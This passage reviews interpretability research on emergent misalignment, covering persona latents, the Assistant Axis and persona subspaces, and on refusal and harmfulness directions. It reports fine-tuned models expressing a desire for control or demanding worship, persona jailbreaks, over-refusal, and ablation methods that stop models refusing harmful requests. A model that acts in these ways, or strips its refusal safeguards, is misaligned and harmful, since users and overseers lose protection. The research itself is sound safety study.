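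The difference-in-means method may also cause part of the disagreement. If an insecure-code model tends to put code in its misaligned answers but not in its aligned ones, the subtraction will capture the presence of code as well as misalignment, and the code will move the resulting vector away from the medical one. Calculating every model's direction from the same set of prose answers would remove that difference, but it would also favour agreement, for the same reason that affects Haseeb and Tahir's directions. Comparing the medical-as-code direction with the insecure-code direction would be a fairer test of the role of format. A high cosine similarity would suggest that models converge within each format, while a low one would suggest that the advice data sets agree for some other reason.

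## Persona features and the persona subspace

Such different bad habits may appear together because fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. To predict text by many kinds of people, a language model has to represent what kind of person is speaking. Training on bad advice may strengthen its representation of people who give bad advice, some of whom also admire dictators. OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would act in other situations. On this account, the bad habits have a common cause that was in the model before fine-tuning.

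Researchers call such a character a persona. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) notes that nobody has defined the word precisely for language models, and that papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". This ambiguity affects how many directions researchers should expect to find, because a trait such as cruelty might have one direction while a whole character might need several.

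### The latents that rise

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for personas in GPT-4o using an SAE with 2.1 million latents. They trained the SAE on middle-layer activations of the base model, which has only been trained to predict text, because they expected the representations that shape generalisation to form during pre-training. They then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning.

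The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers, averaged each latent's activation over the tokens, and ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning had raised that activation. They averaged the increase over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They then added the directions of the top 1,000 latents to the original model, one at a time and at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They tuned the strength of each one so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting these ten directions also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

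The researchers stopped at ten latents, so ten is not a count of how many matter. The search would also miss any latent that affects misalignment if fine-tuning barely changes its activation.

The strongest of the ten is the latent for quotations from morally questionable characters, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. Steering GPT-4o with it makes the model answer like a comic-book villain. In chat data, the latent is most active on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and especially on those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separates these persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93, so it responds more to characters than to rule-breaking in general.

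Six of the other nine concern sarcasm or something close to it: sarcastic bad advice, satire in reported speech, sarcastic remarks in fiction, descriptions of what not to do, understatement and scathing reviews. The remaining three respond to conflict in fan fiction, miscellaneous fiction and first-person narrative. The ten directions are more similar to one another than random latents are, but far from identical.

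Another experiment suggests why training raises the toxic persona latent. When the researchers added only its direction to the original model, the model's loss fell on every data set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every data set of correct advice. Raising the latent therefore helps the model fit the incorrect advice, so gradient descent would tend to raise it.

The latent's average activation perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned models in the study. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the test. That makes it a good detector for this kind of fine-tuning, but it is not the only candidate cause of the misalignment.

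### Different data, different latents

Wang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on a wider set of prompts, sorted by type of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to harm the user with their advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended illegal acts less often and gave fewer absurd answers than those trained on obviously wrong advice.

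The latents that became more active also differed between data sets. Obviously wrong advice tended to raise two of the sarcasm latents, subtly wrong advice raised the understatement latent, and insecure code produced the most unusual pattern. These differences partly predict behaviour. Steering with the latent for sarcasm in fiction produces absurd answers more readily than steering with the others, and that latent was more active in the models that gave more absurd answers. But this comparison uses one training run per data set.

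Steering with different single latents also produced different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while the satire latent did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mix of misbehaviour matched the mix from any single latent. Fine-tuning therefore does more than strengthen the toxic persona latent, even if that latent contributes more to the misbehaviour than any other.

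The method works on other models, with similar complications. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each data set, they took the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then picked about 30 candidates per model whose descriptions sounded relevant. Steering with 25 of the 126 candidates made an aligned model misaligned. Randomly chosen latents from the same pools almost never did, so the descriptions helped identify latents that cause misalignment. But how much a latent had risen did not predict how well it steered the model.

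In Gemma 3 27B, a latent for "evil" jailbreak personas produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest latents each led to a different answer to the same prompt. With one, the model declared that everybody should worship it. Another produced rigid rules for how men and women should behave, and the third produced rhetoric about mobilising the masses. These are hard to describe as one character, although most of the effective latents related to power and control.

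Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the effective latents. They found many stories about villains, accounts of coercive relationships, and sarcastic writing on many subjects. Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even when the documents were lightly edited into answers. New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes produced it at a rate of up to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% in the same model for pairs based on random documents. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that flawed human-written data barely raised the toxic persona latent. One interpretation is that the persona already exists and that the synthetic data, unlike web pages about villains, attach it to the assistant's role.

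### The latents that fall

Fine-tuning also lowers the activation of some latents. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), used the same SAE to examine the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. Adding the directions of many of these latents back to misaligned models made the models behave well again.

Several of the ten latents most effective at restoring alignment were active on advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text. The most effective was the latent whose activation had fallen most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent. It brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherence below 1%, whereas each of the other restoring latents increased incoherence. It is also the most active of all the latents on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages.

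However, subtracting these directions from the original model often did little to make it misaligned. Turning down the assistant persona latent, for example, made its answers whimsical and abstract. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that actively drive misalignment, such as the toxic persona latent, from protective features whose loss allows it.

Subtracting the toxic persona direction suppresses misalignment, and so does adding the assistant direction. At most one of these interventions can work by removing the cause, which makes it harder to infer a cause from suppression. The two latents may inhibit each other downstream and be opposite ends of one mechanism. Their different effects on the original model count against a simple version of this idea, in which weakening the assistant latent would make the model act more like a villain.

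Vetter and colleagues saw the same thing in open models. After medical fine-tuning of Gemma 2 9B, adding back a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment from 27.5% to 1.3%, but it seems unlikely that a lack of politeness had caused the misalignment.

### Choosing latents by their effect on an answer

A latent can change a great deal during fine-tuning without affecting the behaviour in question. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore selects latents by estimating how much each contributed to a particular answer. The method needs only the misaligned model, not the original.

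Take an answer that the model has actually given, and let L be the model's loss on it, which is high when the model finds the answer improbable. If a latent with direction d helped to produce the answer, then returning the activation's component along d to its usual value should raise L. Testing this directly would take a separate run for each of two million latents. Instead, the researchers approximate the rise by

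δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

where a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of L with respect to a. The second bracket measures how much more of d the activation contains than usual, and g·d measures how L would change if it contained slightly more. If a contains 3 units more than average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2, then δ is 0.6. One gradient serves for all the latents, but the estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between a and ā.

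To isolate misalignment, the researchers sampled an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt and subtracted the δ of one from the δ of the other. This cancels much of what the two answers share, such as the topic. They averaged the differences over 35 pairs from a model trained on inaccurate health information, then steered with the top 100 latents by this average. Compared with the top 100 latents by change in activation, more of these could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

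The same procedure ranked the same latent first in a different model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. This "provocative" latent is most active on heated political argument. Adding it to aligned models gave the largest increase of any tested latent in both behaviours, 53% for misalignment and 40% for undesirable validation. A villain and a flatterer are very different characters, so this result fits poorly with the view that each disposition belongs to a persona. The latent may represent something more like extremity of tone, which either character can have.

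### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

With SAE latents, researchers find a direction first and then work out what it represents. The persona vectors of Chen and colleagues (2025) instead start from a description of a trait. As Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the method, researchers prompt a model to show the trait, such as being evil, and separately to show its opposite. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or fail to show the requested behavior. The persona vector is the difference in means between the two sets of remaining answers.

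The method therefore always gives one vector per trait, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues found evidence that other vectors work too. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Useful vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, about as soon as the model could write coherently enough for the test. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final vector for the same trait, which means about 9% of their squared length lay along it. Early vectors still steered the finished chat model. Prompting for a trait in different ways also gave vectors that all worked but brought out different facets of the trait.

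Persona-vector measurements are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model to have an explicit character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training it on incorrect answers. The paper's persona-vector measurements are correlational, as it acknowledges. A prompted persona also differs somewhat from a fine-tuned disposition, since the models that Li and colleagues instructed to be evil misbehaved in a different pattern from those they fine-tuned.

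To see how personas relate to one another, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extracted vectors for 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon, in each of three open models. For each vector, they had the model answer 240 questions in the role under five prompts, and averaged the activations on the answers that stayed in character. After centring, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance among the role vectors, depending on the model. By this measure, personas vary along more than one dimension, but far fewer than the thousands available.

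The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The order of the roles along it was very similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92), while later components were less similar across models. Since the model's ordinary behaviour lay at one extreme of the first component, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in its default role minus the average over all the other roles. Steering towards the Assistant end made the model less likely to follow jailbreaks that ask it to play a harmful character.

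They also tried raising the activation's component along the axis to a fixed minimum whenever it fell lower. With the best settings, this cut harmful responses to such jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability.

The axis measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant persona, but gives little indication of which persona it has moved toward. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon complied with more harmful requests. Across many roles in one experiment, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explains roughly a quarter or less of the variance. Moving away from the Assistant makes harmful answers possible, but at least one other direction must determine whether the model gives them.

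### A subspace extracted before the fine-tuning

If fine-tuning activates a persona that already exists, researchers should be able to find it in the original model and prevent misalignment by blocking it. Nadaf tried this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model that Soligo and colleagues used.

The extraction compares the model's activations on the same text under two descriptions of the speaker. The model first generates a response under a neutral prompt, then processes that response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the text is identical, any difference in activation must come from the description. For each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf collected these differences with 12 pairs of descriptions and kept the four leading singular directions.

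Nadaf compares two of these rank-4 subspaces by projecting vectors from one onto the other and calculating the average fraction of their squared length that remains. For random subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, the expected fraction is 4/5120, or 0.00078. The observed average was 0.513, 657 times as large.

That ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because it is easy to exceed the overlap between random subspaces. An overlap of 0.513 also means that nearly half of each domain's persona subspace lies outside another's. Subspaces for writing style, extracted in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801. Comparing the persona and style subspaces directly is more informative, and shows that they are mostly distinct. The part of the persona subspace common to the four domains had an overlap of 0.182 with the corresponding part for style, and of 0.097 with that for topic.

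The interventions are the stronger evidence.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without it; 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Projecting the subspace out of the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without it |
| Adding the subspace to the original model, which had no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | none with a random vector |
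| Projecting the subspace out of a fine-tuned model as it writes | 36% fewer | 1.6% more with a random subspace |

The subspace overlaps considerably with the Assistant direction, with an average cosine of 0.565. But the projection does more than interfere with the assistant role by blocking movement along the Assistant Axis. When Nadaf removed the shared part and repeated the experiment, misalignment was again 0.0%.

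Projecting the persona subspace out of the gradient stops the weight matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along that subspace. This had no effect on misalignment. Training can still change what a layer writes in other directions, and later layers can turn that change into activity along the subspace without their own weights changing along it. Consistent with this, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change in the fine-tuned models.

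Editing the weights after fine-tuning may have failed for the same reason. Nadaf projected the subspace out of the writing matrices, then added it back to the activations in increasing doses. Misalignment reappeared at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay within the space the edit had cleared. Two other edits also failed, but all three acted on the same set of weight directions, and Nadaf judged them by the probabilities of fixed answers rather than by the text the models generated.

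Once a model is misaligned, removing the original persona subspace removes only about a third of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%; last row of the table). Soligo and colleagues removed about three quarters in the same base model by ablating a single direction, taken from the misaligned model itself, at a single layer. The questions and judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that a trained disposition depends largely on directions that the prompts about reckless speakers do not reveal.

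Nadaf favours the interpretation that the model treats bad training data as evidence about who wrote it. The support for this is thin. The first training step on insecure code shifted probability towards misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift that both shared. A step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more directly than a step on insecure code. After training, the models trained with the educational framing gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code without the framing, which is the opposite of what the interpretation predicts.

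The most serious problem with the headline result is that the projection also reduced measured adherence to the narrow task, giving bad advice, from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model could not learn to give bad advice, we would expect it not to generalise from bad advice. But the zero is hard to interpret, because Nadaf measured adherence on the same alignment score as the broad misalignment, so anything that raises that score everywhere will appear to eliminate the narrow behaviour. Nadaf acknowledges that the projection may have removed the capacity to represent a bad character of any kind. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, since it probably carries much less of the model's normal activity.

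This work also has only one author and tests one 14-billion-parameter model with one fine-tuning method. According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt found that the same projection reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. They also found that steering away from the persona direction during training, instead of projecting it out, raised misalignment from 24% to 51% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

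### Neighbouring latents

There is an explanation of emergent misalignment that does without characters altogether. A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, suggest that training on insecure code strengthens harmful features simply because their directions lie nearby. If fine-tuning moves an activation by α along the insecure-code direction, a latent with direction d changes by roughly

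α (d·d_insecure)

so a push of 10 units raises a latent at a cosine of 0.2 by 2 units, whatever the two represent.

They found the 100 latents whose activity best distinguished insecure from secure code, the 100 that best marked secure code, and the 100 that best distinguished toxic text. They then measured how similar each code latent was to its closest match among the toxic-text latents, and averaged these similarities for each type of code. In Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. The secure-code average is about what the closest of 100 random directions would give in that model, so only the insecure-code latents are closer to the toxic-text latents than chance. The same was true of latents for incorrect health, career and legal advice.

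An average similarity of 0.209 could come from a small overlap between the two groups rather than from general closeness. It would result if 17 of the 100 insecure-code latents were also toxic latents and the rest were at chance. Similarity predicts how misaligned a model becomes within the Gemma family, but not reliably across all five models. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity, 0.303, but gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the others.

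A filtering experiment is closer to a causal test. Minegishi and colleagues took a mixture of secure and insecure code and removed the half whose latents were nearest to the toxic ones. Training on the remainder gave 57 misaligned answers, compared with 87 for the full mixture and 84 after removing a random half. Using a language model to pick out the harmful examples instead gave 59, nearly the same as filtering by latents. They describe their analysis as mainly correlational because they did not move the directions closer together or further apart.

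Proximity and personas could both contribute. Text in which people write careless code may also contain more abuse, which could lead the model to represent the two close together and associate both with one kind of person. But proximity alone does not explain why adding the toxic persona direction lowers the loss on bad advice. Because of this effect, training would raise that latent even if it were perpendicular to everything the data were about.

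### One cause or several

If a persona were a single cause with many parts, blocking enough of it during training should prevent misalignment for good. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, come close to testing this. In Llama 3.1 8B they selected a small set of latents that could both induce misalignment in the original model and repair it in a fine-tuned one. During fine-tuning they added a penalty whenever one of these latents moved beyond its value in the original model in the harmful direction. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

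max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is its activation in the model under training and z₀ its activation in the original on the same text. The penalty leaves all other latents free to change.

With latents chosen from financial advice alone, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average over six domains. The models still learned to give the bad advice, with a relative loss of only about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. This avoids the main weakness of Nadaf's experiment, because the method removed most of the broad misalignment while leaving the narrow behavior largely intact. The same latents worked in all six domains, which is good evidence for a common component.

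With longer training, however, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence that it returned through other features or layers. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues also found that training bypassed a penalty on a persona vector by using alternative directions. Nadaf's own projection still worked after a second pass through the data, but it removed a whole subspace, which also removed the narrow behaviour.

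The latents are also not interchangeable controls for a single disposition. Vetter and colleagues found that the latents best at inducing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 could not reliably suppress it across fine-tunes, while another Gemma 2 latent reduced it to about 1%. They suggest that suppression works when the latent matches whatever drives the misalignment in that model.

"Persona" is therefore better understood as a label for several overlapping causes than for a single one. Fine-tuning on bad advice tends to weaken the default assistant persona and strengthen some mixture of villainy, sarcasm and extremity, in proportions that depend on the data. The causes overlap enough that blocking a few latents can stop most of the misbehaviour for a while. The best reason to revise this view would be an experiment that blocked Nadaf's subspace throughout long training and showed that misalignment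 stayed at zero while the model still learned the narrow task. The alternative routes would then appear to result from incomplete blocking.

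## Recognising harm and refusing it

Refusal is easier to study than a persona because a model either answers a dangerous request or declines it, and software can score which it did. With a persona, it is hard to say when an experiment has found the whole of it. Researchers have looked for the directions responsible for refusal in many models, so refusal is the best-studied test of the claim that a disposition is one direction.

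Arditi and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found this direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones. Ablating it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results don't rule out other vectors with the same effects.

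### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for those other vectors in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They first defined a refusal direction by two properties. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer requests it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

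Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, in all seven models tested. The loss was 40% smaller on average when the new directions were ablated instead, so the difference-in-means direction probably contains something besides refusal.

Next they searched for whole regions of such directions. Take n perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ. The cone between them contains every nonzero vector of the form

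r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. A subspace would also include negative multiples, and these could not all work. If adding b₁ makes refusal more likely, adding −b₁ should make it less likely. Wollschläger and colleagues call the cone a concept cone when every direction in it has both properties.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this began at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. Five is therefore the largest size that worked reasonably well, and it doesn't measure how many mechanisms there are.

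A cone can exist even if the model's decision depends on only one direction. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever a single weighted sum s·h exceeds 1, where s = (b₁ + b₂)/√2. On a harmful request with h = b₁ + b₂, the sum is 1.41. Ablating b₁ or b₂ halves it to 0.71, which is too low for a refusal, and ablating any direction between them lowers it at least as much. Adding any of these directions raises the sum. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though its refusals depend only on the component along s. With five perpendicular edges, ablating one would remove only a fifth of the sum, so this single-direction explanation would work only for requests that the model barely refused.

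### Perpendicular directions that interact

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute their outputs from the edited activation, and those outputs may contain less of the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

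*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a similar interaction. Adding a direction for a compliant persona suppresses refusal, although that direction's cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. The addition cancels a little of the refusal direction, but too little to explain the effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one at every layer leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. When they penalised violations of this condition in their search, they still found several refusal directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those found before it. Each new direction had a weaker effect than the last, but a much stronger one than a random vector.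 In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one.

This rules out the possibility that one direction works only by weakening another, but the directions could still share a final step. In the weighted-sum example, ablating b₁ leaves the amount of b₂ unchanged, but both contribute to the same sum. The experiments are stronger evidence for several inputs to refusal than for several separate refusal mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which they generated using the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

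In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse jailbreaks and studied how its activations shifted. One dominant direction governed refusal. Several smaller directions, perpendicular to it, represented features of the request, such as a hypothetical story or role-play, and promoted or suppressed the dominant direction. So fine-tuning can change a model along several dimensions and still affect its behaviour mainly through one.

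### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, such as a question about a picture the user did not attach or about the chatbot's childhood. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice. Four concern requests that are incomplete, are unanswerable, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. The last is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

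For each kind, they calculated a difference in means from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. Repeating this with different prompts of the same kind gave nearly the same direction, with average cosines above 0.95. They describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical between kinds. The 55 values for Gemma 2 9B average 0.55 but range from −0.06 to 0.92, and only about a third fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The leading singular direction accounts for about 61% of the 11 vectors' total squared length.

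A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared refusal direction than it looks, because every kind except over-refusal was compared with the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average activations for these kinds and for the harmless pool were all equally far apart, any two kinds and the pool would form an equilateral triangle. The two vectors from the pool would then be 60 degrees apart, giving a cosine of 0.5 even if the kinds had nothing in common.

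The cosines far from 0.5 are more informative. Five of the kinds of safety refusal have cosines between 0.73 and 0.92 with one another, so they have much in common. The lowest cosine, −0.06, is between incomplete requests and over-refusal.

Steering hides most of these differences. At the highest strength, adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control. The rates are similar partly because none can exceed 100%. At a lower strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of harmless prompts, while those for hate speech and crime made it refuse all of them. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the direction for incomplete requests did not change how many harmful prompts the model refused, even at the strength used for the main results.

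The choice of direction did affect how the models refused. When steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, Gemma answered harmful requests by saying it was only a program and could not act in the world. With most of the safety directions, it objected that the request was wrong or dangerous. The pattern was less clear in Llama 3 8B, where even the first direction produced more safety objections than any other kind of response.

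Ablation revealed more structure than steering did. Removing one direction derived from safety prompts nearly eliminated Gemma's safety refusals. Gemma had also declined every request in four kinds unrelated to safety, and after the ablation it still declined between 34% and 45% of each kind. Those refusals must therefore depend partly on something other than the removed direction.

Steering Gemma along each of the 11 directions produced refusal almost every time, but in a test that mixed all the kinds, ablating any one direction ended at most 14% of refusals. Refusal therefore does not depend on any single direction, even though each is enough to cause it. This may be because the model has backups. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found "hydra" refusal features that stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed.

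To support the idea of a shared component, Joad and colleagues report that ablating a direction estimated from all 11 kinds together ended 70–87% of refusals, depending on the model. But the 87% matches the result for a direction built from safety prompts alone, and directions from simple mixtures averaged only 35–46% over five random draws. In Qwen, individual draws ranged from 17% to 64%, so ablating two directions built in nearly the same way can have very different effects.

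Joad and colleagues then used SAEs with 16,384 latents to look for what the 11 kinds have in common. For each kind, they ranked the latents by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. In the middle of the three layers they examined in Gemma, 893 latents were on all 11 lists, and about 280 others were on only some. Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared core with a tail of latents for particular styles and subjects, such as legal disclaimers or requests to transcribe audio.

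However, the size of the core depends on the cutoff. If fewer than 1,000 latents fire more often on refused prompts, the ranking fills the rest of each list with latents that do not distinguish the two groups, and these may be the same ones in every list. The labels also vary with the data. One latent appeared to respond to missing attachments in the combined data, but to requests about malware in the crime data. A latent in the core may therefore respond to a feature of the request and have no direct role in refusal.

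Most of these directions come from comparing prompts that differ both in what the user asks for and in what the model does. Joad and colleagues also compared harmless requests that a model refused with harmless requests that it answered, so that only the refusal differed. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. The usual "refusal direction" may therefore largely reflect the model's recognition of harm.

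### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognising harm from refusing it by examining two tokens. One is the last token of the user's instruction. The other is the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting tokens and just before the model's reply.

Zhao and colleagues used the model's mistakes to find out what each token represents, and they describe the result in a forum post also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepts lie near harmful requests that it refuses, so the activations group by harmfulness. At the last token of the prompt, the accepted harmful requests lie near accepted harmless ones, so the activations group by whether the model will refuse. They took a harmfulness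 direction from the first token and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell the two apart by counting refusals. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No".

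| Request | Answer without steering | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction changed the answer about the bomb but not the answer about the cake. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly" and left the answer about the bomb alone. The harmfulness direction changed the answers as we would expect if it affects the model's judgement of the request.

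A commenter on the post pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may be shallow, and suggested that it mostly promotes words that express refusal. Similarly, in Galeone and colleagues' experiment with made-up entities, the direction that could change the behaviour promoted the opening words of a refusal. So the direction in Arditi and colleagues' work may control how a reply begins more than whether the model objects to the request.

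Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this hardly changed the harmfulness representation. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Later results on jailbreaks are mixed. *HARC* (2026) confirms that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separable, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a finding by Ball and colleagues that effective jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness representation.

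It also cites a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues (not the group that studied emergent misalignment), which argues that a difference in means at the end of the instruction may reflect wording instead of harm. The experiment with "Certainly" and "No" counts against a simple version of this objection, because there is no obvious reason why a vector for wording would change the answer to a question about harm.

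### How many directions recognise harm

According to Zhao and colleagues' post, harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. The consistency of refusal directions fits the high cosines that Joad and colleagues found among safety refusals. The variation in harmfulness directions seems to conflict with the results of Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each subconcept of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate, and decomposed the probes' weight vectors by SVD. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length, as it would for 55 vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.95.

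However, each probe learned to separate ten prompts about its subject from the same ten harmless prompts, which came from a collection called Alpaca. The common direction may therefore represent anything that sets those harmless prompts apart. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports such a problem with another standard set of harmful requests. Every prompt in that set ended with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt did. A detector using only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99, until Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation.

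Shah and colleagues' probes were right 90% of the time on test data from the same sources as their training data, but only 65% of the time on other data. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a research report on another model, also used Alpaca prompts as its baseline, but found that subcategories of harm occupy a "shared yet structured" space rather than converging on one direction.

More than one direction can detect harm, even if the 55 vectors do lie close together. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were also accurate, so each subconcept had at least two perpendicular directions that could detect it. The second set of vectors was somewhat less uniform than the first, with a single direction accounting for at least 84% of the total squared length in every layer.

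Removing the shared direction also had little effect on the model's behaviour. When the researchers ablated it, the share of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts rose from 89% to 91%, and it was again 91% when they ablated all 55 directions. Steering along the dominant direction could make nearly every answer safe, but SVD leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary, so this does not show whether the steering strengthened or weakened the recognition of harm. Writing a harmful answer may depend on different weights from recognising a harmful request.

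Llorente-Saguer ran a similar removal test with a different outcome. The main experiments cover 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and two ways of reading their activations. One takes the largest value of each coordinate across all prompt tokens, and the other uses only the last token of the formatted prompt. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, a single direction detected harmful requests well under either reading. Llorente-Saguer then removed the difference in means from the activations of four chat models and fitted a new detector to what remained. Before the removal, every AUC in this test was at least 0.98.

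| Model | AUC after removal, largest values | AUC after removal, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.516 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.540 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.657 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.680 | 0.788 |
| Mean | 0.598 | 0.780 |

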